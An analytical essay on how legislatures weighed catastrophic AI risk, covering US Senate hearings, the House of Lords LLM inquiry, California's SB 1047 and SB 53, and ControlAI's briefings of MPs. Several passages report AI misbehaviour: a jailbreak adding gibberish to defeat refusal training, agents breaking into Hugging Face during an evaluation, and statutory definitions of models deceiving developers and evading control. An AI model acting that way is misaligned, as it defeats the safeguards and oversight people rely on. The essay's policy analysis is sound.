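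Companies changed their conduct during these months, but not obviously because of the hearings. Seven of them made voluntary safety commitments to the White House four days before the July 2023 session. Blumenthal complained that month that the commitments were vague and unenforceable, but no hearing in the series led to a law that replaced them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models, and the institute negotiated those agreements itself.

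The subcommittee also did not publish findings on whether the witnesses were right. Russell testified that nobody yet knew how to control superhuman machines, Dally testified that such machines were fiction, and the subcommittee left both statements in the record without comment. It did obtain executives' positions under oath. Altman's request for a licensing agency became the most useful of these in 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be a disaster.

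## The House of Lords inquiry into large language models

Unlike Blumenthal's subcommittee, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, published a judgement on which warnings about AI it believed. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came out on 2 February 2024. The committee called concern about existential risk exaggerated, but it also wanted compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models and a government power to stop their release.

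### How the committee gathered evidence

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to the House of Lords' inquiry page, *Large language models*. The members chose large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a manageable case study, and asked what Britain should do about them over the next one to three years. They set this time frame before hearing any witnesses, so a danger that might take ten years to arrive was always likely to rank low.

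The committee questioned 41 witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google and University College London. Its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, gave members a kind of technical help that the senators lacked. Wooldridge had a conflict of interest because he directed research at the Alan Turing Institute, which was one of the witnesses, and he agreed to restrictions as a result.

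More than a dozen groups representing authors, musicians and publishers submitted evidence because companies were training models on copyrighted work. Neither ControlAI nor the Future of Life Institute is on the list of witnesses, though anyone could respond to the call for evidence. The case for taking extinction risk seriously depended largely on Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate two months earlier.

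### Russell and Blunsom disagree

Russell gave evidence on 19 September 2023 beside Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that they disagreed less than their reputations might suggest. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from language models, and certainly none that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Russell said he would not completely disagree about the models that existed then. He thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle".

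Russell thought the most important ability AI still lacked was long-term planning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond could plan less than a tenth of a second ahead with the same method. People get round this by making a big decision first, such as going to a committee meeting, and working out later which foot to move. Russell said that AI with this ability would be far more useful and far more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

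Stowell asked what an existential risk would look like, because members found the idea hard to grasp. Russell described a system that pursues a badly chosen objective and uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also gave a slower example, saying that simple pricing algorithms have learned to collude without communicating, and that chatbots talking to hundreds of millions of people might similarly push countries towards a war without anyone knowing why. Lord Griffiths remarked that Russell had said all this with a smile, and that it had frightened the life out of him. Baroness Harding steered the panel back to the next one to three years.

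Russell gave his most useful evidence in answer to her questions. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but his research group and others had found that adding a string of gibberish to a request could defeat that training. He compared AI safety with nuclear power, where a regulator makes the operator prove that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before anyone builds the plant. He doubted that any developer could guarantee even that its model would not copy itself. A legislator who could not judge his forecast about superintelligence could still have asked an independent laboratory to test the finding about gibberish.

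A week earlier Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had told the committee that AI was underhyped. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, he said the computing power available to a model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow another million-fold in the next. The committee's report, citing a government paper, gives the past growth as 55-million-fold. The committee also questioned him about his investments in AI companies. It found no suggestion that these investments had influenced policy, but asked for more openness about how officials handle such conflicts.

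### How the committee ranked the risks

The committee took its severity scale from the government's National Risk Register. A "minor" event kills one to eight people, a "moderate" one 41 to 200, and a "catastrophic" one more than 1,000, with matching bands for economic damage. The committee treated existential risk separately.

| Risk | Likelihood and time frame | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate security risks over three years, with minor to moderate effects | Models make existing crimes easier and cheaper |
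| Bias, discrimination and loss of privacy | A present concern, with no probability given | Models learn from biased or personal data, and firms adopt them before safeguards exist |
| Uncontrolled spread of open models | A "credible" risk, with no date | Nobody can recall a model after its release |
| Catastrophe, from biological or chemical weapons, destructive cyber tools or failed infrastructure | Not likely within three years, but possible | Attackers would still need skill and materials, and the most advanced cyber tools did not yet exist |
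| Existential risk | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten | No existing system could cause it, and experts disagreed about the long term |

The committee named loss of control as one of five ways in which models might cause harm, but did not give it a separate row in its table of risks. It discussed loss of control mainly under existential risk, but put self-improving agents that copy themselves and break into other systems under catastrophic cyber tools. The committee took the cyber part of the loss-of-control argument more seriously.

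The threshold for catastrophe is also inconsistent. The summary requires both more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage. The chapter on risk requires either deaths or losses above £10 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

### From testimony to a finding

On existential risk, the committee's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. It described a scenario in which people build highly intelligent AI into important systems to gain an advantage. They then either hand over control little by little or find the AI pursuing aims that conflict with human welfare.
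2. It found that no existing system could do this. Blunsom and Russell had both said as much about language models, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute called current abilities "meaningfully different" from those required.
3. It considered when that might change. Russell would not promise 20 years. Some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while other people thought such developments unlikely.
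4. It acknowledged that experts had reached no consensus, and concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of an existential disaster.
5. It put dates on the conclusion, ruling out such a disaster almost completely for three years and with less confidence for ten.

The three-year judgement was reasonable, since even the witness most worried about superintelligence thought a major component was missing. The ten-year judgement had much less support. A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 suggests that an existential disaster by then is unlikely, but it is a weak reason to tell ministers that concern is exaggerated. The committee also quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out his colleagues' figure of five years.

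The committee's wording also leaves the size of the risk unclear. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which a "remote chance" is about 5% or less and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee meant its words in that sense, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years, well above a "remote chance", though it probably did not mean this. Molly Hickman has complained that verbal probabilities hide disagreement, and here two members could have signed the same sentence with very different risks in mind.

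The summary uses the word "exaggerated", but the chapter's conclusion is milder. In it, the members hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew, and said the government had a duty to monitor every possibility without being distracted from opportunities and nearer risks. A minister who read only the summary would have seen a more dismissive finding than the evidence supported.

The committee got the idea of distraction from its witnesses, before the Zurich experiments had tested it. One of these witnesses was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also warned against using "speculative claims of AI risk" as a reason to protect big AI companies from competition. The committee knew that some organisations had an interest in playing risks up or down, and it devoted part of its report to regulatory capture, so it could have been equally suspicious of the claim about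 distraction.

### The criticism of government policy

The committee's complaint about the government was better supported. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce that was meant, among other things, to encourage the use of safe AI. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who gave evidence, said the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

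The government had meanwhile put £400,000 into a competition on fairness in AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination, told the committee that it had no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists. This is some of the more concrete evidence that catastrophic risks can attract money while work on present harms is underfunded. It does not establish that the spending on catastrophic risks caused the underfunding, since nobody showed that the commission would otherwise have received the money. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said its work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed.

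The committee asked for a "more deliberate focus on near-term risks", but the heading of its recommendation about balance described a shift towards opportunity, with more computing power, better skills and help for university start-ups. Moving attention from extinction to discrimination was therefore not its main aim. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes Stowell, who feared that caution over "far-off and improbable risks" would make the country miss such opportunities. As in the American state committees' reports, economic growth competed strongly for attention.

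### What it recommended

The committee told the government to address near-term risks by expanding its work on cyber security, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation, with elections as a priority. It wanted a public register of AI risks that included harms to society. It also wanted regulators to have powers to inspect AI systems and penalise serious wrongdoing, and the Law Commission to review who is liable when a model causes damage.

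On catastrophic risks, the committee started from McLean's point that officials know which signs to watch for in a pandemic, but nobody had agreed on any for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, the technical ways AI could cause a catastrophe and the signs that one was approaching.

The committee also wanted compulsory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. If there was a credible threat to public safety, officials would be able to order changes, suspend a release, recall a product or make websites take a model down. The committee thought it naive to rely on promises from a few companies, whose leaders could change overnight and whose foreign competitors might not make the same promises.

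These powers resemble those of the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate. The committee recommended them without accepting that extinction was a serious prospect. It only had to believe that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly and that the government could not then stop a release. But it rejected "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" for the time being, and did not say which law would give officials the new powers. A short bill could have granted them without being the extensive legislation the committee rejected.

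### The government's reply

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had told the committee that the government preferred not to introduce new statutory rules for now. He acknowledged that the tone of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk, and said that any gaps in its powers over unsafe models would be evidence for further regulation. The government's formal reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), followed on 2 May, a month after the conventional deadline.

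Labour won the general election that July, so a different government answered when the Lords debated the report in November. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger objected to the phrase "remote chance" and to the three-year horizon (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). Lord Kamall, a member of the committee, asked about the compulsory tests. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work still listed no bill on frontier models.

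### How the judgement has held up

The three-year forecasts run until February 2027 and the ten-year one until 2034. By October 2026 there had been no publicly known AI disaster on the committee's catastrophic scale. The 2024 British election had not led to a lasting dispute over its result, which was the committee's worst case for disinformation. This record is consistent with the forecasts but is weak evidence about the probability of extinction.

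The committee's technical assumptions have become outdated faster. In early 2024 it wrote that agents able to move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks did not seem to exist. About 29 months later, according to OpenAI, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not meet the committee's definition of a catastrophe, but it happened within the three-year window and involved an ability the committee had treated as a step towards one.

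The gap in long-term planning that Russell identified has also narrowed as agents have become able to manage longer tasks. The committee found that dangerous enough systems did not exist, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports that finding at least up to December 2025, but the committee's reasons for it have weakened.

The warning about voluntary promises has held up best. Altman's reversal on licensing shows how far a company's position can change even under the same leader.

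### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It presented the bill as a response to severe risks to human rights.

The Lords committee had also considered a single regulator. In the House of Lords transcript of one session, Lord Kamall asks whether existing sector regulators would handle language models better than one regulator with power across all sectors. His committee stayed with the existing regulators, but its findings gave the human rights committee's proposal some support. It found that the equality commission lacked specialists, as well as the money to pursue legal remedies, and the Royal Academy of Engineering said that no regulator was directly responsible for problems that cut across sectors, such as bias.

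A comprehensive bill could deal with those gaps without addressing loss of control. Someone unfairly rejected by an automated system needs a regulator that can investigate the decision. The Lords' compulsory tests would take place before anyone could use a model, and a human rights bill would include them only if its drafters chose to. Under the two-month convention, ministers have until mid-November 2026 to reply.

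## California's two bills on catastrophic risk

The California legislature passed a bill requiring tests of the most dangerous models less than seven months after the Lords committee asked British ministers to make such tests compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one source of catastrophic risk. The law requires companies to disclose their precautions but leaves them free to release what they build.

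### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups sponsor bills, and three sponsored this one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is linked to the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Economic Security California Action was mainly concerned with the market power of the big cloud companies. Encode Justice is a youth movement that campaigns for safe and fair AI.

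A 38-page staff analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the version that senators first heard that April. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and models that performed about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", meaning abilities that would make any of the following much easier to cause:

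- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of similar severity

A developer that could rule these out would certify that under penalty of perjury. The staff thought most developers could not rule them out. Those developers could still train their models, but only with strong security, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the models down. They could not start training a model, or release it, if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

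The item about autonomous crime expressed the loss-of-control argument in legal terms. It would have required showing only that a model could do the damage, not that it had aims of its own, which is the most disputed part of the argument. The bill also avoided the unreliable probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about by using a standard of unreasonable risk, which courts already apply to other dangerous activities.

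### Objections to a harm that had not happened

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", which had "no basis in reality". The committee's staff replied that this contradicted what industry leaders and prominent academics were saying in public, and quoted the extinction statement and supportive remarks from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

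That reply showed only that serious people held the belief, and the bill's supporters did not claim to have seen the harm. Wiener wrote that tests suggested existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying of systems more capable than GPT-4 that "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to" copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. Both sides therefore placed the danger in future models but disagreed about whether that was a reason to wait.

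Most of the written opposition was compatible with the harm being real. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, and even cited "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". It expected the computing threshold to be obsolete within a year. It also said that developers had to prove a model safe before training it, when they could test it only afterward. The staff pointed out that this misread the bill, which let a developer proceed with safeguards if it could not determine beforehand that a model was safe. But they accepted that several definitions were vague, and Wiener agreed to work on them.

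In a May letter to another committee, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), opponents said they shared the goal of safe AI but thought the federal government was already dealing with the matter. This position was easier to hold for companies whose executives had been warning Congress about catastrophe for a year.

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted it to be stricter. It argued that no developer could reliably tell in early testing whether a cyberattack would cause $500 million of damage or somewhat less. It also asked for independent audits so that companies would not assess their own work.

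### Four witnesses with two minutes each

Legislators heard little of the loss-of-control argument at an Assembly hearing on 18 June 2024, as CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), shows. Each side had two witnesses, with two minutes each. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, told members that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI start-up and spoke for Economic Security California, warned about a ruined electricity grid and another pandemic. He said that current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might. Nobody mentioned extinction or explained why a model might escape from its developer.

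The opposition called a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company and Ronak Daylami of CalChamber. The scientist conceded that the bill would not cover his company's model, but he feared that rules for large models would hurt the small firms that build on them. He complained that legislators were restricting "linear algebra". Daylami objected to the shutdown requirement and to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models.

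Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what harm waiting would do, since many opponents called the bill premature. He answered that governments had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the consequences. The comparison supports acting early in general, but it is little evidence that AI will cause mass casualties. A critic could also reply that privacy breaches were already a familiar harm when legislators ignored them.

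Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took no position on the bill but gave the most useful technical evidence. He estimated that safety tests on existing models took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, which would be a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. Members could use this estimate without deciding whether the danger was real. It is also lower than the price of the cheaper measure in the earlier break-even example, but it covers only the tests, not the lawyers, security or delay that compliance might add.

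Wiener repeatedly called the bill "light touch". He said he had turned down requests for a licensing system, strict liability (under which a developer pays even if it acted reasonably) and a right for private citizens to sue. He also said the bill's liability was much narrower than what developers already faced under ordinary injury law. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked whether the bill would stop lawsuits under that law. Wiener said it would not, so developers would have faced the new liability on top of the old.

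Patterson had not had time to absorb the amendments, which people were still studying outside his office the day before. CalChamber was also still reviewing them. Patterson told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democratic chair, apologised for the rush. She asked whether the law should wait for harm to occur, as it usually does, or act beforehand when the harm is so large that everybody in the room would want to prevent it. She added that nobody had told her they disputed the bill's list of catastrophic harms. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records that the committee approved the bill and that Patterson and two other Republicans did not vote on it.

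The largest AI companies split over the bill in August. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency 15 months earlier, and said Congress should set the rules. Anthropic, which had sought changes and got some, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### Amendments and votes

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer contains the safety determination or the threat of perjury. It would instead require developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators added a cost test that limited the bill's coverage of newly trained models to those whose computing power cost more than $100 million. They also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, after complaints that nobody can switch off a model others have downloaded.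 A nine-member board, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and open-source software, would approve later changes to the computing threshold.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, close to what the Future of Life Institute had requested. Mass casualties from a cyberattack or an autonomous model now counted as a critical harm even if the damage was less than $500 million. The bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it gave them 72 hours to report safety incidents. A model acting on its own without a user's request, or the escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

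Nate Soares's complaint that the bill more or less asked for annual safety reports is therefore unfair. He is right that the bill became weaker overall and that it avoided the word "extinction". In its findings, the legislature mentions weapons of mass destruction and AI "not properly subject to human controls", but never the possibility that humanity might end.

The Senate had first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to *SB 1047 veto*, an article on California Compute, a site that supported the bill. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though many of the amendments were concessions to industry. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

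### Newsom's reasons

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

He objected mainly to the bill's scope. It applied to the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

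These complaints point in opposite directions, as Senator Wiener's office said in its reply. One implies that the bill covered too few models, and the other that its requirements were too heavy for those it covered. The complaint about small models has some merit, because officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost test. The complaint about settings has the same gap as the "precision regulation" that IBM's witness proposed to the US Senate, because neither covers the possibility that a model breaks out of a laboratory before it has any customers.

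Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. If "trajectory" means the trend in what models can do, such evidence can exist before a disaster. But in the same message he praised bills against "specific, known risks" and federal guidance on "demonstrable" ones. He did not say how much evidence of a trend would be enough, so developers and legislators could not tell from the message what would change his mind.

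The blogger thezvi answered Newsom's veto message line by line in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly required having a safety policy, disclosing it to the state and following it. That description plays down the release ban and the audits, as Soares also did from the other direction.

CalChamber (2024) thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener's office replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, condemned the veto and raised concerns from both sides of the distraction debate. Its statement, quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), cited the damage AI was already doing to democracy, civil rights and the environment, as well as unknown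 catastrophic harms. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks within 30 days. Sacramento's fight over catastrophic risk that year did not stop bills on present harms from becoming law, though it may have taken up time that legislators could have used to pass more of them.

Soares thinks SB 1047 suffered because its supporters were not frank about extinction. The veto message is some evidence against him, since Newsom accepted that the danger was real but rejected the bill's way of addressing it. However, the message may not give all of Newsom's reasons, and much of the state's most valuable industry was asking for a veto.

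### What the working group counted as evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that experts would help the state develop a better-founded approach. Three academics came to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so it would be hard to describe the group as uniformly convinced that AI poses catastrophic risks.

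*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, took up the question that Newsom had left open. It argued that simulations, testers' attempts to make a system misbehave, and the history of other technologies can count as evidence for policy, along with harms already observed. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without seeing one used. It also noted that evidence bearing on loss of control had grown even since the draft that March.

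The nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems, because physicists had a tested theory of the bomb and nobody has one for very capable AI. Tests that outsiders can repeat are a better foundation, within the limits that Uuk and colleagues described.

The report also discussed tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which knew more about the damage their products did than they told the public. These cases do not show that AI is dangerous. They do show why a legislature might demand information from the firms that hold it, and this was the direction of the report's recommendations:

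- Developers should disclose how they acquire data, test their models and keep them secure.
- Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models for dangers.
- Employees who report problems should be safe from retaliation.
- The state should collect reports of serious incidents, much as aviation authorities do.
- Any threshold should be adjustable, and should not depend only on the computing power used in training.

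The authors did not endorse or oppose any bill. Their case for disclosure did not require deciding whether loss of control was likely, and neither do the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener had begun 2025 with a small bill to protect AI employees who report dangers and to plan a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the working group published its report, he added disclosure requirements based on its recommendations. Newsom signed the amended bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

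| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
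| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
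| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, then 30% for later violations, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This partly addresses a gap in Newsom's idea of judging a system by where customers use it, which leaves out internal use.

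SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

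So the statute includes loss of control, but an escape is catastrophic only if it could cause damage on that scale. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

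Much could depend on these words in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Because it injured nobody, lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether the evaluation was designed to elicit such deception, and how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe. The test under SB 1047 would have been simpler, because it required only that a model act on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

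### Why the second bill became law

The two bills make a useful comparison because so much stayed the same. They had the same author and the same governor, and many of the same experts were giving the same warnings. At least three other things had changed by September 2025:

1. The duties were narrower. Without the release ban, compulsory audits or new liability for disasters, developers had less to fear. The revenue threshold also gave start-ups less reason to object.

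2. A leading company endorsed the bill. Anthropic did so in September 2025, before the final votes. Trade groups continued to object, but they could no longer speak as if the whole industry did.

3. The governor had his own experts' advice. In 2024 he had asked for rules based on evidence, and in 2025 he could sign a bill that followed the recommendations of people he had chosen.

Because these changes came together, nobody can say which of them decided the outcome. But the testimony alone is a poor explanation, because legislators already had warnings from Hinton and Bengio in 2024, and the governor still vetoed that year's bill.

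It is more plausible that the warnings led to the two bills and shaped their wording. An organisation formed to reduce catastrophic risk from AI sponsored the first, and few people would have written evasion of control into a statute if researchers had not spent years describing it. The warnings may also have influenced Newsom, who accepted in his veto message that the state should act before a catastrophe. It is harder to credit them with the duties that survived, because someone worried only about fraud or corporate secrecy could have supported most of those.

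The law also affects companies less than its list of duties suggests. Several leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and some had done so. SB 53 usefully discourages companies from dropping the practice, but a company can still write a weak framework and comply with it fully.

A company that writes its own framework can leave its requirements unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The public may also find enforcement hard to follow, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary.

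### New York and the question of audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. The legislatures of both states had passed a rule that could have stopped a release, but neither governor accepted it.

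New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, while California relies mainly on an emergency agency and its attorney general. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

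Neither law requires an independent audit, and two later California bills dealt with who should check developers' claims. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. That defence might attract companies that would fight a compulsory audit, but it could also lead them to seek out the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, auditors would enrol with the state and follow rules on independence.

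### Federal attempts to override state law

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, a power known as pre-emption. SB 1047 expressly gave federal law precedence, and Wiener told the Assembly hearing that a uniform national rule would be ideal. He supported state action because he did not expect Congress to pass one.

In 2025 some Republicans tried to block most state AI laws without replacing them with a national safety law. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It would have threatened rules on deepfakes and automated hiring as well as rules on catastrophic risk, so people with quite different worries about AI had a common reason to oppose it.

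That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting standard at least as strict as SB 53's, the law allows California to let developers comply with that standard instead.

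## Briefings and hearings in Britain and Canada, 2024 to 2026

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI gave legislators private briefings of about 45 minutes, with no opposing witness and no published transcript. By comparison, witnesses on SB 1047 had two minutes each to persuade a committee in Sacramento. ControlAI began the briefings in September 2024, and by 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 legislators' signatures on a statement about extinction risk. Two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill followed, but the government has not proposed the binding regulation that the statement calls for.

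### How a briefing works

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez, who leads this work, first looked for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, and cold emails to other members got more replies than she had expected. When someone did not answer, she kept writing, and a few members thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleague might be interested.

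She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had briefed by mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly through occasional use of chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

The method she describes goes roughly like this:

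1. She shows the member the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of people who signed it. She does not open with the claim in her own voice, because she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to make it convincing.
2. She explains that AI is "grown, not built", since its behaviour comes from training, and quotes Dario Amodei's guess that people understand maybe 3% of how such systems work.
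3. She describes an experiment on whether models will scheme against their developers, and hands over press articles.
4. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public may use them. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.
5. She asks the member to sign ControlAI's statement and then to act in public, for instance by questioning a minister or tabling an amendment.

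The last step became more prominent after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he or she could actually do about the problem.

The first step suits members who cannot check the technical argument, but it deserves some suspicion for the same reason. A member who sees Bill Gates on the list learns who is worried, but not whether they are right. Some members object that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists and departing employees give the same warning. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

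A committee chair could invite a sceptic such as Yann LeCun to answer these arguments, but in a private briefing a member hears the sceptics' case only if the campaigner raises it. García Martínez does tell other advocates to be open about how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She also tells them never to change the message to suit a party, and says she has noticed little difference between parties.

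### Signing a text that mentions extinction

In its statement, ControlAI reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

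Before the launch, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to a text containing the word "extinction". The group ignored them, and García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. She will change a minor point after a little criticism, but wants much more evidence before she gives up a core message. The advisers were wrong, and their mistake is some of the best evidence for Nate Soares's view that candour does less harm than people fear.

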